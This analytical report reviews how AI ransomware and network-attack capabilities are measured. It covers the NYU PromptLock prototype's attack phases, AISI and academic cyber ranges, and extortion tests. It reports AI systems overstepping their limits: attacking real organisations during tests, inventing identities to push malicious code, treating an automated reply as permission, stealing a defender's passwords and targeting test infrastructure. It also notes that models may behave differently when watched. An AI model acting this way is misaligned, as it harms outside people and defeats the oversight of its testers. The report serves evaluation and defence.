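1. **Reconnaissance.** The model writes code that collects basic facts about the machine and lists the files in the user's folders.
2. **Leverage.** It picks out the files that look sensitive, then writes code to read them and summarises what they contain.
3. **Launch.** It decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the chosen files, and writes the code to do so.
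4. **Notification.** It writes a ransom note based on what the earlier phases found.

Raz and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. The researchers chose such models partly because commercial providers block ransomware-related requests and may suspend the customer's account. A criminal could also use open-weight models to avoid these restrictions.

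### Three disposable targets

The models attacked three machines. Two were virtual, one set up as a Windows personal computer and the other as a company's Linux web server. The third was a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap physical computer, which stood in for the embedded controller of an industrial machine. The researchers could restore all three quickly from saved copies.

Before each run, the researchers planted 200 to 500 files. Most were harmless documents, pictures and manuals, but ten were sensitive. The personal computer might hold a tax return and a list of passwords, the server might hold staff records and the keys to a cloud account, and the controller might hold a firmware update and the settings for safety interlocks, which stop a machine when it becomes dangerous. Because the researchers knew which ten files were sensitive, they could check whether the model chose correctly.

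"Ransomware 3.0" describes an experiment of 30 runs, with ten different sets of files for each target. But each model's scores on each target come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests ten runs per model per target, so there were probably 60 runs in all.

### What the models achieved

These are the success rates that Raz and colleagues give for each task, in percent:

| Task | Larger model: personal computer | Larger model: server | Larger model: controller | Smaller model: personal computer | Smaller model: server | Smaller model: controller |
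|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect facts about the machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| List the files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick out the sensitive files | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Read the sensitive files | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Choose an action | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry out the action | 70 (theft) | 90 (encryption) | 100 (destruction) | 50 (theft) | 80 (encryption) | 90 (destruction) |
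| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The larger model did worst at reading the files, a task the smaller model did very well. It frequently refused the request because the files appeared to contain private data, so its low scores mainly reflect propensity rather than ability. The refusals didn't stop the attack. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model refused to read the files on the server, but the program moved on and the model encrypted them anyway. The encryption step began about 75 seconds into the run.

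Raz and colleagues also counted files, which gives a more precise picture than counting successful runs:

| Measure | Model | Personal computer | Server | Controller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten sensitive files that the model found | Larger | 83% | 78% | 48% | 69% |
| | Smaller | 78% | 72% | 38% | 63% |
| Share of the model's chosen files on which the action worked | Larger | 91% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
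| | Smaller | 86% | 90% | 93% | 90% |

Both models were much worse at finding the sensitive files on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that a list of passwords is obviously sensitive, whereas a configuration file may be vital to a machine without being private, so the model might have to examine the file's contents to see why it matters. Many of the planted files on the personal computer had names that revealed their contents, such as one that identified the file as a list of the family's social security numbers. These names may have inflated the scores there.

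The first measure also does not account for false alarms. A model that marked all 500 files as sensitive would score 100% without showing any judgement about which ones a victim would pay for.

Washington Square News and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* both misreported these results, saying that the models identified between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files. The true range across the three targets was 38% to 83%. The reported range seems to combine averages for two different skills, the smaller model's for finding files and the larger model's for acting on the files it had chosen.

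### Where the scores conflict

Raz and colleagues write that success in the leverage phase requires the model to identify all ten sensitive files, but some of the scores they report are too high to fit that rule. The larger model scored 100% on the controller, which would mean it found every file in every run, but it found only 48% of them. The smaller model scored 70% on the controller, which would mean it found at least 70% of the files overall, but it found 38%. The larger model's scores on the other two targets have the same problem.

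The researchers evidently applied a looser rule. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model found nine of the ten files, and they say that reading the files was the only task that failed, so they must have counted nine out of ten as a success. Even a threshold of nine would be too strict to explain the controller results, so perhaps any plausible list of files was enough. The share of files found is the better figure to use, because the researchers state exactly what it measures.

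The scores for reading files don't fit the stated rule either. The smaller model supposedly succeeded at reading in all ten runs on the server, but it picked out the right files in only seven. If reading counted as a success only when the model had first found all ten files, it could have succeeded in at most seven runs. Raz and colleagues probably scored each task separately, based on whatever the previous task had produced.

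Raz and colleagues report average success rates of 65% for theft, 85% for encryption and 95% for destruction. The encryption and destruction figures match the table, but the theft figure is slightly too high. The theft scores on the personal computer, 70% and 50%, average 60%. Including the smaller model's one successful theft from the server raises the average only to about 62%.

The perfect score for the ransom notes also doesn't mean that every note showed knowledge of the victim's data. Raz and colleagues say that every run produced an accurate, personalised note, but they also say that the note in their detailed example was not personalised because the model had refused to read the files. The larger model failed to read the files in 23 of its 30 runs, though it could still have mentioned file names in those notes.

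These conflicts don't undermine the basic finding that the models could write working code for each action. They matter most to anyone using the table as a baseline for newer models, because a later team that actually required all ten files could give a better model a lower score.

### Encryption that the attacker might not be able to reverse

Ransomware needs recoverability as well as damage, and here the two models differed greatly.

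Raz and colleagues checked whether the encryption code followed the published standard for the encryption method. The larger model's code always did. The smaller model had succeeded in eight of its ten runs on the server, but its code was correct in only one of those. If only correct encryption counts, its success rate falls from 80% to 10%, and the combined rate for the two models falls from 85% to 50%.

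Files encrypted by incorrect code may still be recoverable. If the code scrambles them in a consistent but non-standard way, the attacker can adapt the decryption program to match. Raz and colleagues think this would work for most of the errors they saw, but a few might leave the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable. The smaller model's true rate of recoverable encryption is therefore between 10% and 80%. Comparing the code with a standard came closer to measuring recoverability than the five earlier studies did, but only trying to restore the files would have given a definite answer.

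The errors also weaken one of the prototype's supposed advantages. Raz and colleagues found that the model never wrote exactly the same code twice, and they expect this variety to hinder defenders who look for known malicious code. But if the model makes a different mistake for each victim, the attacker may need a different decryption program for each one, and a criminal group whose decryption often fails will find it harder to persuade the next victim to pay.

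### The cost of a run

A complete run used about 23,000 *tokens*, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Raz and colleagues estimate that this would cost about 0.70 US dollars at the rates for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* quoted the figure as a sign of how cheap such attacks could become.

The 70-cent estimate is too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists a price of 1.25 dollars per million tokens that the model reads and 10 dollars per million that it writes. At those prices, the run's 23,000 tokens would cost between about 3 cents, if the model only read them, and 23 cents, if it wrote them all. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article on the model's launch, gives the same prices, so a later price cut doesn't explain the difference. The run would cost 70 cents only if the average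 price were about 30 dollars per million tokens.

The mistake weakens the researchers' own argument, because the correct, lower price makes the attack look even more affordable. But they did not run the prototype on GPT-5, which might use more tokens for the same work or refuse to do it.

The researchers add that open-weight models could reduce the price to nothing, but that leaves out the hardware. The team ran its models on a machine with two graphics processors, each with 45 gigabytes of memory, and a criminal would have to buy or rent something similar. More importantly, the estimate covers only the steps in the test, not the cost of gaining access, negotiating and laundering the money. Saving a few cents, or even a few hundred dollars, on writing code would matter little next to those costs.

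### What the model did and what the researchers supplied

Raz and colleagues describe the prototype as fully autonomous, because no human intervenes after it starts. But a person can also control an attack by deciding beforehand what the program will do. The work divides roughly like this:

| Part of the attack | What the researchers supplied | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | An infected machine and the permissions of its user | Nothing |
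| Planning | The phases, their order and the instructions for each task | Corrected scripts that failed |
| Finding valuable files | An instruction to look for sensitive ones | Wrote the code to list files and chose among them |
| Choosing an action | A menu of theft, encryption and destruction | Chose from the menu |
| Stealing files | A server to receive them and a ready-made upload routine in reserve | Wrote the first upload script |
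| Encrypting files | An outline of the method, and the code that handled the key | Wrote the encryption code |
| Destroying files | A description of what the code should do | Wrote the code |
| Demanding payment | A fixed payment address | Wrote the note |

The reserve upload routine makes the theft scores hard to interpret. If the model's script failed, the program could send the files with code the researchers had written, a leg-up in TIBER's terms. A successful theft therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote a working script.

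The researchers' own code handled the encryption key, so the test shows that the larger model could write correct encryption code, but not that it could set up a ransomware scheme in which the attacker can reliably restore the data.

Raz and colleagues had decided that the models should choose theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. The models almost always did. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of tactical skill, because there were only three options and the machines had names that a specialist would recognise at once. The server's name identified it as part of a company's working website, and the controller's name contained the usual abbreviation for an industrial controller.

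In one run on the server, the smaller model chose both theft and encryption. Raz and colleagues call this the only incorrect choice, though the table still gives the model 100%. Criminals might well prefer the combination, because double extortion requires both. If the scoring allows only one right answer per machine, a model can't get credit for a better plan than the researchers had in mind.

The controller runs tested a wiper rather than ransomware, because the code overwrote the files beyond recovery. Raz and colleagues present destruction as sabotage that would disable the controller, but they told the model to leave system files alone and keep the machine stable. The test measured whether planted files disappeared, not whether any machinery stopped. The attacks in Poland showed that even wrecking real control equipment may not stop the process it controls.

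The researchers are open about much of what they left out. The prototype does not:

- infect the machine in the first place
- gain administrator rights
- spread to other computers
- try to evade security software
- negotiate with the victim or collect a payment.

The menu of actions also includes nothing aimed at backups. Raz and colleagues argue that their modular design would let some of the missing parts be added, which may be true, but they did not test a version with any of these additions. The missing parts include several of the hardest, and a system that succeeds at each part separately could still fail to combine them.

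Outside experts disagreed about how much the model contributed. Toby Lewis, a security specialist whom ReversingLabs quoted soon after the discovery, saw little difference from existing modular malware and called AI "more of an assistance tool". That seems to slightly understate the model's role, since it chose the files as well as writing the code. But his description fits the experiment better than "autonomous" does, because the model made each choice within a task that a person had defined.

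### How ESET found the prototype

The prototype became famous before anyone outside the team knew it came from a university. On 25 August 2025, the security company ESET found it on VirusTotal, the file-checking service Guo and colleagues had used. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov could tell only that someone in the United States had uploaded it, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it on 26 August as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

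The NYU team had uploaded the program. Raz said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his group did so during final testing. iTnews reported that the researchers had not clearly marked it as academic work.

Later, iTnews wrote that ESET had judged PromptLock to be functional ransomware from malicious actors, and Infosecurity Magazine (2025) referred to an "initial belief it was criminal malware". ESET's own statements were more cautious. It had seen no attacks that used PromptLock, and from the start it thought the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But its press release, ESET (2025), called the discovery a possible turning point in how cybercriminals operate, and the first CyberScoop report described the program as "in the wild". A reader could easily have concluded from these descriptions that criminals had written it.

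There were signs that they had not. The payment address reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin, so a criminal using it would never have received the money. Lewis noticed that several samples had come from one source within a short time, and guessed that an academic or independent researcher was testing whether security tools would detect them. Raz told iTnews that the episode showed such systems could deceive security experts. The episode is weak evidence of that, because ESET suspected a proof of concept within a day. It is even weaker evidence that the prototype could carry out a real attack, because ESET was identifying what the program was designed to do and did not measure how well it worked.

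ESET published a correction on 3 September, after the NYU researchers contacted it. The company said their prototype "closely resembles" its samples, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. By then, criminals were using AI in real extortion, as SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) pointed out, but with a different kind of tool.

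ESET and the NYU team gave conflicting accounts of whether the prototype had a working function for destroying data, and the conflict remains unexplained. ESET said in its announcement that the function appeared not to be implemented, while in its press release it described the function as present but inactive. Tom's Hardware thought it sensible for a controlled experiment to leave destruction out. But Raz and colleagues report destroying files in 19 of 20 runs on the controller.

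The most likely explanation is that ESET examined a different version. The team uploaded its samples while it was still testing, and ESET found them several days before the evaluation ended. ESET may instead have overlooked the destruction function because the program contains only instructions from which a model can write the code, but this is less likely, since ESET recognised the encryption function, which works the same way. ESET's remark describes only the files it found on VirusTotal, so it doesn't show whether the version in the experiment worked.

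ESET also considered the threat less serious than the researchers did. Raz and colleagues argue that changing code defeats traditional defences. Asked about detection in an interview published by ESET, Cherepanov said that the scripts may change but the program that requests them stays the same, so security software can flag it. He did not consider the existing version a serious threat. Raz and colleagues recommend that defenders watch access to sensitive files, restrict connections to outside AI services and plant trap files, which are canary files used to warn a real organisation rather than to score an experiment.

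The upload also exposed a weakness in the team's containment. The virtual machines and the Raspberry Pi protected other people's data but did not control the attack program itself. Raz and colleagues say they released no usable ransomware samples, and NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program will not function outside the laboratory. Even so, an outside company obtained seven samples and extracted the instructions inside them. TIBER testers have to remove their malware when a test ends. A team that builds a working attack tool for an AI test needs a similar rule for its copies, including any it sends to a malware-checking service.

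## Simulated objectives in whole-network tests

The NYU prototype worked on a single machine that the researchers had already infected, so the model never had to cross a network. Testers can test that part of an attack in a *cyber range*, an isolated imitation of a computer network built for attack and defence exercises. The AI system has to work through a chain of machines to reach an objective, which is the proxy for damage. In most of the ranges that testers used in 2026, the objective is to copy data, recover a credential or leave a marker, and only one of the ranges described here ends in disruption.

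### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The attack begins with reconnaissance and ends with taking over the network and extracting data. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A run counts as complete only if the AI system finishes every step, but AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed.

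Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The average of 22 therefore combines three complete attacks with seven that stopped, on average, a little past halfway and did not reach the objective.

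AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two of ten for GPT-5.5, based on AISI's first announcement. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

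Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit, so a larger budget might have produced more complete runs. In other respects the range was easy. The network was small and had no defenders or defensive tools, and the AI system started with access to it and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks by itself once it has access, and that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown.

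### An industrial target

In AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", the AI system has a destructive objective, which is to disrupt the control software of a simulated power plant. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed to complete the simulated attack on an industrial plant. They got stuck in the ordinary office systems that an attacker has to cross before reaching the plant's controls. AISI notes that Mythos Preview's failure does not necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Meta's ransomware test had the same weakness, because the Llama models failed too early to show whether they could encrypt anything.

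The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. As in The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network. AISI doesn't describe what the model did to the simulated plant, so readers can't tell how much the model had to understand about the machinery, or whether sending a few correct instructions was enough.

The impact is simulated, so the result depends on how the range's builders chose to make the plant respond to an attack. A model that passes may be able to reach and operate the controls but not stop a real plant.

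### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called "Zero Energy". It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route deliberately planted for the attacker to find.

The objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. The AI system proves it has done this by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

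Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are far stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

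A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login credentials, so they skipped some of the work of breaking in. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. The testers had also switched off some Windows protections that worked badly on their virtual machines. One of these protects stored credentials, and switching it off may have made it easier for the models to recover a credential.

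Zero Energy ran automated security software on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alarms. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so the lack of defenders does not make the results irrelevant to ordinary companies.

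The final step is still only to get a credential. Whoever holds it could probably encrypt or wipe the research systems, but the models didn't have to do either, or even find the research.

### Markers on many machines

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, has no single final objective. It consists of eight ranges containing 156 machines. The AI system receives an entry point and has to take over as many machines as it can within two hours. Only 43 of the machines lie on an intended route of attack, and the rest are decoys or supporting systems.

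To prove that it has taken over a machine, the AI system leaves a marker file there. Where the task requires administrator control, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can change. A program checks for the markers, so the AI system gets no credit for merely claiming success.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best, averaging 31.7% of the scored targets over three attempts, or 46.3% when the testers also gave it the network layout and the locations of specific weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%. That figure excludes 12 runs that stopped because the model refused, so it reflects the model's capacity better than how often it would attack when told to. The best systems' results varied by range, from taking over almost everything to never getting past the entry point.

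These scores aren't comparable with AISI's, though they look lower. The models AISI tested could work for many hours, and a run of The Last Ones has one end point, whereas each machine in AgentCyberRange adds to a percentage.

Some of the ranges have defences, including antivirus software, decoys that raise an alarm and, in some cases, an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. The attacking systems repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. But the overall score averages defended and undefended ranges, so it doesn't show how much the defences reduced the attackers' success.

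Liu and colleagues list 12 categories of technique that their ranges cover, including moving between machines, finding passwords and keeping access after a restart. None involves encrypting or deleting data, stopping services or removing backups, so an AI system could score 100% without doing anything from MITRE's "Impact" category.

The scoring also rewards breadth, and the testers tell the AI system that limited control of many machines will usually score higher than full control of one. A ransomware group might prefer the reverse, since administrator control of the one server that holds the backups could be more useful than access to 20 laptops.

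In one range, the AI systems took over the company's internal wiki but missed the way into the next system because they did not search the wiki thoroughly for passwords and other useful information. This failure is more directly relevant to extortion, because a criminal who wants to threaten a leak has to search in much the same way for documents the victim would pay to keep private. The models in the NYU experiment only had to search a few hundred files on one machine.

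### Adding a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a defender directly by running Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on several networks, first alone and then against an AI defender. The defender was another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, that a company can run on its own hardware.

On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect *flags*, hidden items that prove access to a machine. On two more realistic ones, from a company that supplies exercises to military and government clients, the measure was the number of machines under the attacker's full control. These are the results with the whole network under the defender's protection:

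| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Larger company, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours | 11 of 13 in just under 5 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | 0 of 15 in about 7 hours | 0 of 15 in just under 5 hours |

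On the two realistic networks, the defenders started 30 minutes early with a full description of the network and administrator passwords, whereas the attacker had to discover everything. The attacker was noisy even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy, so the results probably overstate how easily a defender would detect a careful attacker.

The defenders of the 30-machine network achieved a perfect defence by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This counted as a complete success because the score counts only flags. For customers, the effect would have been the same as an attack that took the company's website offline. A test that also measured whether the company could still operate would have recorded a serious disruption caused by the defenders.

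The result for the healthcare provider and the government agency also exaggerates the defender's effect, because the undefended attacker had much more time. It took over 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, but it had taken only three after its first session of about four hours. The defended runs lasted roughly seven and five hours, so a fair comparison would be with those three machines, or with the eight that the attacker held after an undefended session of more than 11 hours. In the run with alias2-mini, the researchers credit the network's existing security, because the defender had put many of its protections in the wrong place.

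Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in their summary that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but some of their own results are higher. The attacker took 11 of the technology company's 13 machines (85%) against alias2-mini, and up to 21 of 30 flags (70%) when the defender protected only one machine on the larger network. The results do support the claims that a defender can slow or stop this attacker and that the outcome depends heavily on what the defender does.

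None of the runs tested what the attacker would do after taking control. Taking over a healthcare provider's machines counted as the end of the attack, but a ransomware group would only then begin to encrypt records.

### Why most ranges stop at access

The ranges differ in almost everything except where they stop:

| Range | What completes it | Who or what responds | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
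| The Last Ones | All 32 steps, ending in data extraction | Nothing | 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | All seven steps, ending in disruption of a simulated plant | Nothing | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Recovery of an administrator credential | Automated security software | 12 of 12 runs |
| AgentCyberRange | No single end point; a marker on each machine | Security software and an AI defender in some ranges | 31.7% of targets on average, without hints |
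| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Flags, or full control of machines | An AI defender | From none to most of the targets, depending on the defence |

Convenience probably explains much of this pattern. A program can instantly check whether an AI system has found the right string or left a file in the right place. To score an encrypted network, the tester would have to apply the attacker's keys, try the backups and decide how much of the company could still work. Damage can also spoil the rest of a run, because an AI system that wipes a server may destroy its own route to the next one.

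Range builders have also adopted a practice from human security testing, where professionals prove they have access, stop and write a report. Liu and colleagues do this explicitly, making reporting the last of their four stages of an attack.

Developers' own definitions of danger also focus on breaking in. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ranks its models' abilities. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can qualify either by finding unknown flaws in hardened systems and writing working attacks for them, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A developer could establish the first ability without any test that ends in encryption or disruption.

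This emphasis is reasonable for wipers, where access is often the hard part, but ransomware requires more work after access. The NYU prototype encrypted a handful of files on one server, and none of these ranges adds evidence on whether AI can do the same across a network before anyone intervenes.

Sabotage requires different knowledge, because an attacker who controls an engineer's computer still has to know which settings matter and how the machinery will react. Cooling Tower is the only range here that tests any of this.

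These gaps can all be avoided. The machines in a range are mostly virtual, so testers can treat them as disposable. A tester could fill the servers with invented records, put backups on the network, let the AI system encrypt everything, and then try to recover the records. This would be safe as long as the AI system stayed inside the range.

### When AI systems under test attacked real targets

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly went outside their test networks. While pursuing harmless flags and markers, they attacked real organisations and people.

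In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that left another company's test environment connected to the open internet. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, also disclosed a breach by AI agents that month. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests.

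AISI's testers, by contrast, had connected the AI systems to the internet on purpose, so that the systems could download tools as a human attacker could. They had also switched off the developers' *classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges.

In ten of those runs, an AI system acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm, but it acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

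These counts show that the behaviour is possible, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it would happen elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, about a fifth of its 43. But the runs were not independent, because one AI system left behind public messages and reusable accounts that later ones found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort.

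Several controls failed together:

- **Network access.** The AI systems could reach the whole internet when they needed only a source of tools.
- **Monitoring.** AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Nothing was watching the test itself as it ran.
- **Scope.** The instructions did not tell the AI systems to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought this necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.
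- **Task design.** In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the AI system to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

The last of these is only part of the explanation, because some AI systems behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI is also unsure whether Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

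The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. He is right that this set-up made it possible, and AISI says much the same. AISI adds that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The incident weakens a common argument for realism in these tests, because internet access may make a test more realistic but also makes a real attack possible.

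AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the AI systems had left there. It is putting detailed network controls on its ranges, and testers will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and adding checks that each task can be solved within its scope. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

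The Zero Energy runs, published two months later, had no internet access. A configuration error again gave the models more access than the testers had planned, but because the runs were offline, the error only made the test easier and exposed nobody outside it.

Even on a sealed network, an attacker can reach one real target, the equipment that runs the test. When defenders blocked its way, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* targeted the platform hosting the range, its management network and the defender's own machine. In another run, it read the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and used the administrator passwords in them to get around the defences. On a commercial training network, an attacker with internet access found published solutions. It appeared to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14.

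These incidents threatened the validity of the scores as much as anyone's safety. To fix the shared-computer problem, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the attacker and defender on separate machines. For the other two problems, they added rules to the attacker's instructions that put the range's equipment out of bounds and forbade cheating. They compare the equipment rule to the rules of engagement that human testers follow. But an AI system has less reason than a human professional to obey such rules, so separate machines are more dependable.

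Test environments described as isolated can also have some connection to the outside. Liu and colleagues say they worked only in isolated environments and restricted the AI systems to the intended targets. But they let the systems install extra software during a run, which usually requires an outside connection. AISI had granted internet access for the same purpose. Testers can avoid the need for a connection by keeping a set of approved tools inside the range.

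### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

After the July incident, AISI studied the same kind of behaviour more safely in a simulated internet. The models attacked software outside the scope of the security test they were performing. Nobody had asked them to carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software they already trust, such as an open-source program to which the attacker has added malicious code.

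GPT-6 Astra nevertheless completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, with the classifiers off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Instructions alone therefore do not reliably keep such a model inside a range.

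The test mainly measures propensity, meaning whether a model chooses to attack without being asked. But these figures count only completed attacks, so they also depend on capacity. Suppose one model attempts the attack in half of its runs and succeeds in half of those attempts, while another attempts it in every run and succeeds in a quarter. Both complete the attack in 25% of runs, although the second attempts it twice as often. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. To separate propensity from capacity, a tester would need to report attempts as well as completed attacks, and also give each model a version of the task in which someone has authorised the attack.

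The figures are limited evidence of capacity because they come from a simulation. GPT-6 Astra used invented identities to deceive simulated developers, but Mythos 5 had failed when it tried the same thing on a real maintainer in July.

How well these results show propensity depends partly on details of the test. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, which could have lowered the rate. But an AI system working unattended may also get no more than an automated reply.

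AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation, which could distort the rate in either direction. A model might attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects someone is watching. OpenAI made a related point when it revised its safety assessment of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after release. It warned that observing no failures in its own tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

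## Testing extortion without a victim

Testers can verify encryption by comparing a file with the original, and disruption by checking whether a server still responds. They have no similar check for extortion, because it succeeds only when a person decides to pay, and they cannot threaten a real company to find out whether it would. Researchers have instead judged ransom notes, tested language models against each other, and measured how well AI persuades volunteers. They have also tested whether models will blackmail someone without being told to. There is little research on the subject, and no published study appears to have measured whether an AI system can make a victim pay.

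### Judging the ransom note

Raz and colleagues evaluated the notes in their ransomware experiment "qualitatively" and counted every run as a success. A typical note addressed the victim by name, described what had happened to the files, listed the sensitive ones and explained what to do next. Both models therefore scored 100%, so the measure cannot show which wrote better notes or whether a newer model writes better ones.

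The researchers also claim that personal details make the attacker more credible, and so make victims more likely to comply. This is plausible, but they did not measure any reader's response. A personalised note could also backfire if a detail was wrong and the victim concluded the attacker was bluffing.

A stricter test could compare the note with the record of the attack. The tester would check whether the attacker took the files the note lists, whether the payment address belongs to the attacker, and whether the attacker could restore the data as promised. A judge who reads only the note could easily miss such faults. In the JadePuffer attack, for example, the AI-written note gave what looks like a Bitcoin address from online explainers, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

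### What happens after the note

A ransom note, even an accurate one, only opens the negotiation. *Κυβερνοεκβιασμός* (2026), an article in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes a negotiation between the Qilin ransomware group and Joe Tarraf of the security company Surefire Cyber, who represented a Montreal retailer that expected to run out of cash in less than a month. Tarraf negotiated for more than two weeks, posing as one of the retailer's IT staff to gain time while his colleagues investigated the break-in. He also got the hackers to list the stolen files and prove that they could decrypt them. An AI tool assisted the victim's side by helping Tarraf choose the tone, timing and wording of his messages.

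An AI extortionist would have to handle requests for proof, delays, and a negotiator who lies about who he is, so a test that ends with the ransom note doesn't measure whether a model can do any of this.

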